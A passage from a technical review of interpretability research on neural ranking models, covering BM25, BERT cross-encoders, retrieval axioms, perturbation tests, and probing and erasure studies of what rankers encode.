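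Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency is an incomplete answer. Deleting a word may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. Integrated gradients has a related problem, since a point halfway between a word's embedding and a row of zeros is not normally the embedding of any word. Some saliency methods have also given unreliable results in tests. Even perfect scores for individual words would leave out how the words work together, as in "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

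Gradient methods do not always give the best results. In Kobayashi and colleagues' translation experiment, the length of the weighted vectors gave better word alignments than a gradient method did.

### How to test an explanation

Testing attention against gradients assumes that gradients are reliable. Bibal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues in which several established methods, including integrated gradients, agreed only slightly with one another. If so, disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention, although Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted that evidence. Jain and Wallace's gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed fairly well, but those are only two methods. Bibal and colleagues conclude that there is still no settled way to evaluate faithfulness. Human ratings of explanations cannot substitute for one because they measure plausibility.

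The answer also seems to depend on the task. According to the review, Vashishth and colleagues found in 2019 that altering the attention weights harms a model much more when it has to relate two texts, as in translation, than when it classifies a single one. The weights also agreed better with other measures of importance in the two-text tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) similarly reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method of training a model to attend elsewhere did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the 2019 dispute was therefore about tasks in which attention matters least. Bibal and colleagues also note that few studies in the debate had looked at models with many heads.

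In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether decoder-only transformers predict better when they attend more to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation). They added a constant to the scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer, which raised the attention they received by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, got worse in the larger one, and showed no net change in OPT-1.3B. But inserting commas at likely clause boundaries did help. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not because of how much attention they receive.

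That conclusion applies to average attention, because pushing every head in the same direction cannot show whether a particular head's weights matter. The experiments on induction heads suggest that some do. The Llama results come from only two random samples per model. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only over a distance of five tokens, while the predictions they tested involved much longer distances.

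*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that combines several of these objections. An explanation is faithful with respect to a stated set of interventions if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires its scores to predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated margin. The second, validity, requires the model to have been trained on the kind of altered inputs or states that the interventions create. Jain and Wallace's substituted weights would fail the validity condition because their models had never been trained with them, and most tests that delete words would fail it too.

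Deletion is still the usual test. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that builds on existing attribution scores and evaluates it on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test removes the highest-scoring sentences from the input and measures how quickly the probability of the original answer falls. The new method did better than the scores it builds on in all 80 comparisons reported for two question-answering datasets and a set of mathematics problems. This is consistent evidence that its scores agree with the effects of deletion, but the validity condition would also require that the models had learned to handle prompts with missing sentences.

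## How neural ranking models behave, and what needs explaining

A ranker's output is an ordering, so explaining it means explaining why one document came above another. For BM25, the standard formula in keyword search, this takes only arithmetic. Lin and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\,\in\, q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\text{df}(t)+0.5}{\text{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\text{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{tf}(t,d)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\big)}$$

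The sum covers every word $t$ that occurs in both the query $q$ and the document $d$. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number that contain $t$, so it is high for rare words. The fraction after it depends on the term frequency $\text{tf}(t,d)$, the number of times $t$ occurs in the document. Each further occurrence adds less than the one before, and the fraction never reaches $k_1+1$, an effect called saturation. A match counts for less in a longer document, based on the document's length $l_d$ relative to the average length $L$. The adjustable parameters $k_1$ and $b$ control saturation and the length correction.

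Suppose the query is "owl diet" and the collection has 1,000 documents with an average of eight words. "Owl" occurs in 10 documents and "diet" in 100. Let $k_1$ be 1.2 and $b$ be 0.75. With natural logarithms, the inverse document frequency is 4.55 for "owl" and 2.19 for "diet". The document "An owl diet is mostly voles and mice" has eight words and matches each query word once, so both fractions equal 1 and the score is 6.74. "Diet tips, diet plans, diet books, diet apps" contains "diet" four times, but saturation limits the fraction to 1.69, so the score is 3.71. If the first document were twice as long with the same two matches, its score would fall to 4.78. "Nocturnal raptors eat mostly voles" answers the query but scores zero because it contains neither query word.

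### What BERT added

Two measures of ranking quality recur in this research. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document in the top ten, or 0 if there is none, averaged over all queries. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the relevance of the top ten documents, with less weight at lower positions, and divides the total by that of the best possible order.

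In January 2019, Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho turned BERT into a cross-encoder, later named monoBERT. They fine-tuned it on labelled query-document pairs to convert the final hidden state of the CLS token into a probability that the document is relevant. Running BERT on every document in a large collection would take too long, so BM25 first selects candidates, usually 1,000, and monoBERT reorders them.

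On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with questions from a search log, BM25 alone had an MRR@10 of 0.187. Reordering its list with the larger BERT raised this to 0.372, compared with 0.278 for the best system before BERT. The BM25 list contained only 86% of the relevant passages, and reordering could not add the rest.

This gain depends on fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Lin and colleagues report that the smaller BERT did worse than BM25 when fine-tuned on few examples, and barely better with 20,000. With full training, though, averaging monoBERT's scores with BM25's gave a lower MRR@10 than using monoBERT's alone, however the two were weighted.

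A separate experiment changed the input to a version of monoBERT that had scored 0.365. Removing position information, so that BERT received an unordered collection of words, lowered the score to 0.307. Word order evidently matters, but more than half of the advantage over BM25 remained without it, so much of the gain must come from better word matching. Putting the document before the query made almost no difference (0.366).

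These scores are out of date. *ABNIRML*, a 2022 paper by MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, compared several rankers on a smaller test set, where a cross-encoder of the monoBERT type had an MRR of 0.809. Cross-encoders based on T5, a Google model that produces text as output, reached 0.857 and 0.868. ColBERT, which encodes the query and the document separately and then compares their tokens' vectors, reached 0.873. Vast and colleagues still described cross-encoders as the most effective rankers in 2026, so the design has lasted better than monoBERT itself.

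### Matching the same words and related words

In *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, Rau and Kamps (2022) separated exact matches from what they call soft matches, where the document uses related words. Their BERT cross-encoder had an nDCG@10 of 0.693, compared with 0.496 for BM25. When they masked every document word that wasn't in the query, the cross-encoder scored 0.499, about the same as BM25. When they masked only the query words in the documents, it scored 0.317, although BM25 would have had no matching words to score.

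The two results show that the model can use either kind of evidence, but not exactly how much each contributes to its performance. Rau and Kamps did not fine-tune the model on masked documents, so it may have done worse simply because the input was unfamiliar. It may also have done better than soft matching alone would allow, because BERT is pretrained to guess masked words and could have inferred some of them from context.

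Only a third of the documents in the cross-encoder's top ten came from BM25's top ten, and 6% came from below position 500. Most of these changes were improvements, but the cross-encoder also moved some highly relevant documents down from BM25's top ten. A ranker that only added soft matching to BM25 might not make such mistakes.

### Testing rankers against retrieval axioms

Before neural rankers, researchers had written down rules that any sensible ranking formula should follow. They call these rules retrieval axioms, although they are closer to rules of thumb than to mathematical axioms. For example, if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of the query word should score higher. Researchers can check from the formula that BM25 follows this rule for any word found in fewer than half of the documents. They can't check a network with millions of parameters this way,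 so they collect pairs of real documents to which an axiom applies and count how often the ranker puts them in the prescribed order.

In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, Câmara and Hauff (2020) tested nine axioms on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they had fine-tuned for web search. They compared it with query likelihood, a classical model that, like BM25, relies on counts of matching words. The table shows how often each model followed six of the axioms. The last column shows how often each axiom agreed with human judgements, counting only cases that included a document judged relevant.

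| Axiom, from Câmara and Hauff | Query likelihood (%) | DistilBERT (%) | Human judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More occurrences of query words raise the score | 99 | 61 | 91 |
| Rarer query words count for more | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Adding words that are not in the query lowers the score | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Query words close together raise the score | 39 | 41 | 18 |
| Words similar in meaning to the query raise the score | 49 | 50 | 44 |
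| Repeating the whole document does not lower the score | 100 | 0 | – |

DistilBERT followed six of the nine axioms less often than query likelihood did, one equally often, and two very slightly more often. But it ranked much better, with an nDCG of 0.363 against 0.263. Câmara and Hauff concluded that the existing axioms are not suited to analysing BERT.

The last column suggests that the axioms are partly at fault. A ranker that followed the closeness rule would usually have disagreed with the human judges. Repeating a document adds no information, so a lower score for the longer version is defensible too, and DistilBERT had seen no such documents in training. The rule about the number of query words is harder to dismiss, since it agreed with the judges 91% of the time. But only 1,416 of the 119,690 pairs used to test it included a document judged relevant, so DistilBERT's 61% comes mostly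 from pairs whose order may hardly matter to a user.

A ranker also has to weigh many considerations at once. It may place a document with fewer query words higher because that document has a better answer, but testing axioms one at a time counts this as a violation. Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues therefore combined 20 axioms in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021). For each pair of documents, every axiom favoured one document, the other or neither. They then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict from these preferences which document the ranker had placed higher.

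At best, the axioms correctly predicted how two BERT-based rankers ordered 61% and 59% of document pairs from MS MARCO, where guessing would give 50%. The same method reached only 64% for BM25, whose formula is fully known, so a low figure can reflect the coarseness of the axioms as much as the complexity of the ranker. Predictions were better when the ranker had given the two documents very different scores.

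The combined axioms have the same weakness as probes, because an axiom can predict a ranker's decisions without describing how it makes them. Völske and colleagues found an example in PL2, a classical formula that counts only exact matches. For document pairs with very different PL2 scores, two of the three most useful axioms were about similarity of meaning, which PL2 does not measure, presumably because documents with many query words tend to contain related words as well.

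### Changing one thing at a time

MacAvaney and colleagues compared pairs of texts that differ mainly in one respect, such as word order, to find out what rankers actually do, without starting from rules about what they should do. They counted a pair as +1 if the ranker scored the first text clearly higher, −1 if it scored the second clearly higher, and 0 if the scores were close. A score was clearly higher if the difference exceeded the median gap between neighbouring results in that ranker's top ten. They then averaged these values over all pairs.

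In the first four rows of the table, a positive number means that the ranker favoured the altered text. In the other rows, it means that the ranker favoured the fluent, formal or correct text. The results for altered texts are based on passages from a 2019 search competition.

| Test, from MacAvaney and colleagues | BM25 | BERT cross-encoder | ColBERT | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
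| Sentences shuffled | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | −0.03 | +0.26 | +0.33 | +0.27 |
| Queries that the text might answer added | +0.34 | −0.22 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Fluent or not fluent | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.24 | +0.07 |
| Formal or informal | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.07 | +0.15 |
| Correct or incorrect organisation named | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.38 |

The neural rankers respond strongly to word order, apparently because they were fine-tuned for search. A BERT-style model trained to compare sentences, but not to rank search results, scored only −0.06 when the words were shuffled.

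Adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage tends to raise its score, while adding a few likely queries lowers it, even though they should make the passage look more relevant. MacAvaney and colleagues warn that publishers could exploit the first effect by padding their pages. They rule out length alone as the reason for the increase, because these rankers showed little preference for longer passages in other tests. On a second set of passages, the irrelevant sentence again raised the neural rankers' scores, but it also raised BM25's (+0.25), so the contrast with keyword search is less consistent than it appears in the table.

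Style has smaller effects, and they differ between rankers. But small changes in wording matter a great deal when combined. The BERT cross-encoder gave clearly different scores to two sentences that paraphrased each other in 82% of cases.

To test factuality, MacAvaney and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type, such as another organisation. T5-large often preferred the correct version, and they suggest that it learned the facts in pretraining. That is plausible, but an association between the words of the question and the name in the answer may be enough to produce this preference. A much simpler method that compares fixed word vectors and was not trained on search scored +0.34 on the same test.

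ColBERT and the BERT cross-encoder start from the same pretrained model, yet ColBERT is twice as sensitive to shuffled words and prefers correct answers more strongly. Their behaviour therefore cannot be predicted from what BERT learned in pretraining. Behaviour can also vary between models with the same design. The researchers trained the cross-encoder five times from different random starting points and tested each copy on passages with punctuation and common words such as "the" removed. The results ranged from −0.33 to +0.31, so some copies preferred the intact passages and others the stripped ones.

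The same tests give a less extreme result for query words than the axioms did. When two passages were equally long, the BERT cross-encoder usually scored the one with more query words higher (+0.54, compared with +1.00 for BM25). When two passages had the same number of query words, it still often scored the more relevant one higher (+0.34), while BM25 did not (−0.03).

### What an explanation has to account for

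Finding something like BM25 inside a neural ranker would explain only part of its behaviour. It is harder to explain how the ranker scores the better of two passages higher when both contain the same query words, and how it combines that signal with exact matches when the two conflict. A good explanation should also predict the ranker's mistakes, such as giving a passage a higher score when it has an irrelevant sentence at the end. Copies of one model can behave in opposite ways, so researchers need to check an explanation on more than one copy.

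Tests like those in *ABNIRML* cannot provide such an explanation, because they change the text and record the score without examining the computation in between. MacAvaney and colleagues doubt that probes and attention analysis can characterise how rankers behave. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that general studies of BERT, such as those on its layers and attention heads, offered limited insight into how it represents relevance. Studies of ranking itself disagreed, with one arguing that BERT prefers matches between paraphrases, while Câmara and Hauff concluded that matching the same words is among its key features. Lin and colleagues judged the explanations "incomplete, to some extent inconsistent, and largely unsatisfying".

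## What probing finds in ranking models and what it leaves unexplained

Researchers make a BERT ranker by fine-tuning a model trained to fill in blanks, so they can probe the model before and after fine-tuning. If a property becomes easier to decode after fine-tuning, ranking may require it. Fan, Guo and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for 16 linguistic properties and three kinds of search in *A Linguistic Study on Relevance Modeling in Information Retrieval*.

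They fine-tuned one copy of BERT to rank long documents for short keyword queries, another to rank passages from MS MARCO that might answer a question, and a third to choose the next reply in an online conversation. They then froze the models, trained small neural networks to predict each property from each layer, and compared each model's best layer with the original BERT's best layer. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the properties before and after fine-tuning.

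| Property, from Fan and colleagues | Documents | Answers | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two words are synonyms | 66.3 → 78.5 | 66.3 → 75.9 | 66.3 → 80.7 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 64.1 → 67.1 | 64.1 → 69.1 | 64.1 → 58.9 |
| Topic | 66.9 → 67.8 | 67.7 → 69.2 | 67.3 → 66.1 |
| Named entities | 83.5 → 83.2 | 80.1 → 81.0 | 82.2 → 80.7 |
| Grammatical errors | 41.8 → 40.6 | 41.4 → 41.8 | 41.2 → 39.7 |
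| Part of speech | 95.9 → 95.7 | 95.5 → 95.5 | 95.7 → 95.6 |

Scores for synonyms rose by 10 to 14 points in all three rankers, which fits the evidence that neural rankers match both related and identical words. Most other changes were small. The "before" model is the same BERT in every column, yet its score for named entities ranges from 80.1 to 83.5. A change of one point is therefore hard to interpret, even where Fan and colleagues report it as statistically significant.

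Fine-tuning improved the reply-ranking model's choice of replies by about half, even though 12 of the 16 linguistic properties became harder to decode from its hidden states.

### Matching and meaning by layer

Many of these properties belong to a single text, but Wallat, Beringer and colleagues (2023), in *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities*, chose four that are closer to ranking. They used automatic tools to label 60,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO. Two of the probing tasks were to predict a pair's BM25 score, sorted into ten groups of equal size, and its semantic similarity, which the researchers calculated from the average GloVe vectors of the two texts. The other two were to find named entities and to resolve coreference, for example by linking "trump" in a query to "the former president" in a passage.

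They probed every layer of two BERT cross-encoders, one fine-tuned on passages and one on documents, and compared them with the original BERT and with random embeddings. Besides accuracy, they measured compression, which accounts for how many examples a probe needs. The BM25 score was easiest to decode at layers 5 and 6, and semantic similarity at layer 4. Fine-tuning on passages barely changed the accuracy of the BM25 probe but clearly raised its compression. Semantic similarity and coreference also became somewhat easier to decode, while named entities did not.

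Probes decoded all four properties less well towards the last layer, with a sharp drop for BM25 at layer 12, where the ranker computes its score. The model may have combined these properties into something else by then, or it may never have needed some of them. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what information the rankers use to estimate relevance.

### Word rarity

Inverse document frequency (IDF), BM25's measure of word rarity, requires counts from a whole document collection, but BERT processes one short text at a time. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, tested whether BERT contains this information anyway. They calculated each token's IDF from 3.2 million MS MARCO documents and trained linear probes to predict it from the tokens of search queries.

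The probe's predictions from BERT's embeddings had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. The correlation was 0.95 for GloVe and 0.78 for Word2Vec, two older sets of word vectors, but only 0.04 for random embeddings. Random embeddings identify words just as well, so the probe evidently did not succeed by memorising each word's rarity.

| Layer, from Choi and colleagues | Original BERT | Fine-tuned ranker | Prefix-tuned ranker |
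|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| 6 | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| 12 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.895 |

Both rankers use the ColBERT design. Other work had found that prefix-tuning, a different way of adapting the model, makes ColBERT a better ranker. The correlation fell at every layer in all three models, but least in the prefix-tuned one. Fine-tuning also changed the attention of the CLS token in the last layer. In the original BERT, no head's attention weights correlated with rarity above 0.08. After ordinary fine-tuning, two heads reached 0.44 and 0.51, although most of the others attended even more to common words.

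Choi and colleagues caution that a probe could find IDF in a ranker even if the ranker does not calculate or use it. Rare words differ from common ones in many ways, and encoding how common each word is helps a model predict missing words, apart from any use in ranking.

### Ranking features in four language models

Most of this evidence is about BERT. *Probing Ranking LLMs* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan, 2025) studied four decoder-only rankers with 7 to 13 billion parameters, two based on Llama 2, one on Llama 3.1 and one on Pythia. All four were adapted to ranking on MS MARCO with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the whole model. Their MRR@10 on MS MARCO was 0.43 to 0.45, compared with 0.17 for BM25.

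Chowdhury and colleagues took 500 queries and the top 100 documents that BM25 returned for each, and ran the pairs through the rankers. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens into one vector. They then trained linear probes, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, to predict 19 features that engineers had designed for older ranking systems, along with several measures of similarity. The score was the coefficient of determination:

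$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average true value. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

The clearest result was for coverage, the number or share of query words that occur in the document. For the query "owl diet", a document that mentions owls but not diets covers one of the two words. In all four models, $R^2$ for coverage was about 0.95 to 0.98. Probes on the smaller Llama 2 ranker also did well on the average frequency of the query words relative to document length, and on how much the product of frequency and rarity varies across the query words. They failed on document length, several totals and maximums, and the BM25 score.

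Chowdhury and colleagues mistakenly interpret a negative $R^2$ as a negative correlation between the feature and the model's activity. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and a probe predicts 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect and positive, but $R^2$ is $1 - 12/2 = -5$. A negative value means only that the probe did worse than always predicting the average, which can happen if it has overfitted its training data.

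Puzzlingly, the probe could decode the average length-adjusted frequency of the query words but not the sum. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of query words, and that number equals the count of covered words divided by the share covered. The model's hidden states therefore contain everything needed to calculate the sum. A linear probe cannot multiply two numbers exactly, but it can often come fairly close, so the failure may reflect the probe or its data more than the model.

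The BM25 result has a similar problem. To calculate IDF, Chowdhury and colleagues treated the 100 documents retrieved for a query as the whole collection. BM25 had selected those documents because they contain the query's words, so words that are rare on the web can be common among them. If a word occurs in 95 of the 100, the standard formula gives it an IDF of −2.85. If the same word occurs in 10,000 of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, its IDF in that collection is 6.78. Each ranker also processes one document at a time, with no information about the other 99, so it could not calculate the values used in the experiment. These problems cannot fully explain the result, because one of the decodable features relied on the same IDF values. Still, the experiment is only weak evidence that the models lack a BM25 score based on a normal collection.

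Chowdhury and colleagues report positive results but no baseline scores for the same language models before ranking training, for models with random weights, or for control tasks. An ordinary language model may well encode which words in a text have occurred before, in which case a probe could decode coverage without any ranking training. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes it as unknown whether LoRA teaches models such features and whether these features improve ranking.

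Chowdhury and colleagues also checked whether the rankings depend on the features the probes found. In the last layer of the two Llama 2 models, they selected the neurons (individual entries of the vector) that were strongly related to the decodable features, and used integrated gradients to estimate how much these neurons contributed to the ranking. The selected group's contribution was in the 95th percentile or above for 79 of 100 query-document pairs in the smaller model and 84 of 100 in the larger one, compared with about 5 in 100 expected for a random group.

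This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but it does not show that they matter because of coverage. A neuron in the last layer can encode several things at once, and a ranker's own estimate of relevance is probably related to coverage. To separate the two, researchers would have to change the coverage information and leave everything else unchanged.

### Removing properties from a dual encoder

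In *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024) tried to do this for TCT-ColBERT, a 12-layer dual encoder based on BERT that compares its two vectors by their dot product. They tested the four properties from the 2023 study, plus question type (such as whether a query asks for a person, a place or a number) and term importance (a classical weight that measures how well a word separates relevant documents from the rest).

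Probes could decode all six properties. The researchers then erased each property from one layer at a time, using R-LACE for classification tasks and a formula that removes a single direction for numerical ones. They ran the remaining layers on the altered states and measured how well the model still retrieved passages.

| Property, from Wallat and colleagues | Most decodable at layer | Directions removed (of 768) | Effect on retrieval |
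|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 score | 9 | 1 | worse, mainly at layers 9 and 10 |
| Term importance | 7 | 1 | worse, mainly at layers 9 and 10 |
| Question type | 10 | 4 | worse, mainly at layers 10 and 11 |
| Named entities | 4 | 8 | worse at almost every layer |
| Semantic similarity | 8 | 1 | no substantial effect |
| Coreference | 4 | 1 | no substantial effect |

Removing a single direction can harm retrieval, which is notable because the space has 768 dimensions. The two negative results show that a property can be decodable from a ranker's representations without an apparent effect on its output, as earlier studies found for other models.

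However, the method removes only linear information. After the erasure, linear probes could no longer predict term importance at all, but a small neural network could still predict it almost as well as before. The later layers of TCT-ColBERT might have used the information that remained. This limitation matters most for coreference, where the nonlinear probe did much better than the linear one even before the erasure.

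Named entities have the opposite problem, because removing eight directions left the probe above the 24% accuracy it would get by always guessing the most common label. The researchers stopped at eight because removing many more would have damaged other information. The effect of losing all entity information could therefore be larger than the measured effect. Some of the measured effect may also come from other information in those eight directions. Removing random directions did little harm to the probes, but for retrieval the researchers compared their results only with the unaltered model.

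There is a further difficulty with BM25 and semantic similarity, because both describe a relation between two texts, which a dual encoder processes separately. To get one vector per pair, the researchers averaged the query's tokens into a vector $\bar{q}$ and the passage's tokens into a vector $\bar{p}$, and then averaged the two. A linear probe with weights $w$ on that vector computes

$$w \cdot \frac{\bar{q} + \bar{p}}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot \bar{q} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot \bar{p}$$

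The probe's output is the sum of one number for the query and one for the passage, so it would rank a set of passages in the same order for every query and cannot measure whether a particular query and passage match. It can still predict BM25 scores to some extent, because long queries with rare words tend to have higher scores whatever the passage. The direction that the researchers removed as "BM25" may therefore encode something like word rarity.

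The same arithmetic may explain the result on semantic similarity, which Wallat and colleagues call surprising. TCT-ColBERT measures similarity with a dot product over all 768 entries, so removing one direction that a probe associates with generally similar pairs leaves nearly all of that comparison intact. The experiment does not support the conclusion that the model ignores meaning.

Even a clean result would not show which directions the model uses for the computation. *Refit the Probe* points out that a model that fails without certain directions needs them, but the computation may take place in other directions that overlap with them.

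### Where the studies disagree

Several of these studies used BERT models and MS MARCO, yet their results conflict.

| Question | One answer | Another answer | Difference between the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe decode the BM25 score? | Yes, in BERT cross-encoders (Wallat and colleagues, 2023) and a dual encoder (Wallat and colleagues, 2024) | No, in four larger rankers (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Type of model, type of probe and how they calculated rarity |
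| Where is it most decodable? | Layers 5 and 6 (2023) | Layer 9 (2024) | The two texts interact in every layer of a cross-encoder, but only at the end in a dual encoder |
| Does the importance of a word become less decodable with depth? | Yes, from the first layer on (Choi and colleagues) | No, it becomes more decodable up to layers 7 to 9 (2024) | Rarity alone, or importance relative to a query |
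| Does fine-tuning on MS MARCO make named entities easier to decode? | Slightly (Fan and colleagues) | No (2023) | News text, or search queries and passages |
| Does it make coreference easier to decode? | No, slightly harder (Fan and colleagues) | Yes (2023) | Links within a text, or between query and passage |
| Does similarity of meaning matter? | Synonyms improve most with fine-tuning (Fan and colleagues) | Removing semantic similarity has little effect (2024) | Decodability in a cross-encoder, or use in a dual encoder |

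Some of these contradictions are only apparent, because the studies use the same name for different tasks. They use "coreference" for links between pronouns and names in ordinary text, links between a query and a passage, and links within a passage. A finding such as "rankers encode coreference" is therefore incomplete without the dataset and the model, and it would be wrong to judge it by counting the studies for and against.

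### How a ranker can compute the parts of BM25 without the score

Suppose a ranker did work much like BM25. A probe for the BM25 score could still fail, for several reasons.

The ranker may count related words as partial matches. In the earlier "owl diet" example, BM25 gives "Nocturnal raptors eat mostly voles" a score of zero. If a ranker treated "raptors" as 0.6 of a match for "owl", whose IDF was 4.55, it would add about 2.7 to the score. Its total would then differ from BM25's even though both weigh matches by rarity in the same way.

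The parts of a BM25 score may also be stored at different tokens. Suppose a query has two words with rarities of 4 and 1, and the ranker stores each word's rarity and number of matches separately at that word. If the rare word has two matches and the common word has none, a simplified BM25 score without saturation is $4 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 8$. If the counts are swapped, the score is 2. In both cases, the average rarity is 2.5 and the average number of matches is 1. A probe that receives only the average of the tokens' vectors cannot distinguish the two documents, because averaging removes the information about which rarity goes with which count.

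Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) give direct evidence for such a division of labour in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*. They intervened on a small cross-encoder and found that it counts exact and related matches in some attention heads, stores word rarity in its embeddings, and combines them only near the end. The BM25 score computed from the actual words need not appear at any layer.

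Ranking models can also contain information that their own scoring does not use. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the token vectors of frozen dense retrievers, which are models that compare vectors instead of matching words. The autoencoder represents each token by 16 features out of 32,768, and Clavié and colleagues ranked documents by applying the BM25 formula to these features as if they were words. For both retrievers that use a single vector per text, this ranked documents better than the retriever's own scoring. The features are spread across documents much as words are, with a few very common ones and many rare ones, although neither the retrievers nor the autoencoder were trained to produce such a vocabulary.

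A model may contain the information needed to compute BM25 even if a probe for BM25 fails. If researchers can build a good BM25 ranker from the model's hidden states, the model may still rank documents in some other way.

### Why a list of properties is not an explanation

Relevance depends on both a query and a passage, unlike part of speech and word rarity, which belong to single words and which a probe can test for at one token. For example, "Owls eat voles" is relevant to "owl diet" but not to "owl habitat". Most of the probes described here predict either a property of one text or a simple measure of overlap that a much weaker ranker could also calculate.

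In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) probed six language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters for relevance itself. They asked each model to judge whether a passage was relevant to a query, then trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer to predict human assessors' judgements. They put all the passages for a query in either the training data or the test data, so the probes could not benefit from having seen a test query during training.

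Probes decoded relevance poorly from the early layers and best from the middle to late ones. Scores are Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When any degree of relevance counted as relevant, the probes reached 0.33 to 0.38, while the models' own answers ranged from 0.19 to 0.38. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.35 and the answers 0.19, so the model's hidden states contained information about relevance that its answers did not reflect. For Qwen2.5-7B, the answers scored slightly higher than the probe.

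These results show that probing is not limited to properties of single texts. But the models were general-purpose judges that had not been fine-tuned as rankers, and the researchers did not intervene on the information they found to test whether the models use it. Even if a ranker does use this information, knowing that relevance is decodable at layer 20 explains little, because a ranker has to represent relevance somewhere to output a score. How the ranker computes relevance remains an open question.

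Probing results also depend on which properties researchers choose to test. Chowdhury and colleagues picked 19 features because they were well known, and left out others, such as links, for which they had no data. A ranker may rely on a feature that search researchers have not named, and probes for familiar features would not reveal it. Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem because they produce features without labels. *Xetrieval* (2026) uses them on dense retrievers, then changes the document vectors to test whether the features affect the score. People still have to work out what each feature represents.

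Finally, a ranker has to combine its information into one score. Suppose two rankers encode coverage and semantic similarity. One adds them, and the other ignores similarity unless at least one query word matches. The same probes could succeed equally well on both rankers, even though they would order many documents differently.

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for combinations of features by probing for the sum of three that they had already decoded. The probe succeeded, but this was almost guaranteed. If three linear probes each predict one feature, adding their weights gives a linear probe that predicts the sum, whether or not the model ever adds the features. The probes also did well on the square and the cube of the sum. Success there was less assured, but a square or a cube is close to a straight line over a limited range of values.

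For similar reasons, Vast and colleagues decided against probing in their 2026 study of cross-encoders. They object that probing results are only correlations, that probes treat each hidden state as a whole, and that probing does not show how a model's abilities interact or how much each contributes to the output.

### Probes as a guide to experiments and training

Training a probe takes little compute, so researchers can use probes to decide what to examine with more demanding methods. Chowdhury and colleagues present their work as a source of hypotheses. Word rarity is the best example so far. In 2022, Choi and colleagues found that it was most decodable in BERT's embeddings. Three years later, Lu and colleagues found rarity information in one dominant component of another model's embeddings. Manipulating that component changed the importance of individual words, which established that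 the model uses rarity information, as probing had only suggested.

Probes have also helped researchers decide how to train rankers. Fan and colleagues trained BERT on one of four linguistic tasks, using labels from a larger model, and then fine-tuned it for ranking.

| Extra training, from Fan and colleagues | Documents (nDCG@20) | Answers (MRR@10) | Replies (recall@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 36.7 | 81.7 |
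| Synonyms | 46.3 | 37.0 | 82.6 |
| Named entities | 45.3 | 38.5 | 80.9 |
| Keywords | 46.8 | 35.5 | 72.1 |
| Type of semantic link between words | 39.1 | 26.7 | 63.9 |

In all 12 cases, training on a property improved ranking if fine-tuning had made that property easier to decode, and worsened ranking if fine-tuning had made it harder. This is the strongest practical result in favour of probing rankers. However, the probes did not predict the size of the effect. In the document ranker, the probe score for semantic links had fallen by only 0.02 points, but training on them lowered the ranking score by nearly 7 points.

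Wallat and colleagues (2023) trained a cross-encoder on ranking and a second task at the same time. They applied the ranking task at the last layer and tried different layers for the second task, including those where their probes had worked best.

| Second task and layer, from Wallat and colleagues | nDCG@10, 2019 queries | nDCG@10, 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 0.674 |
| BM25 score, layer 6 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
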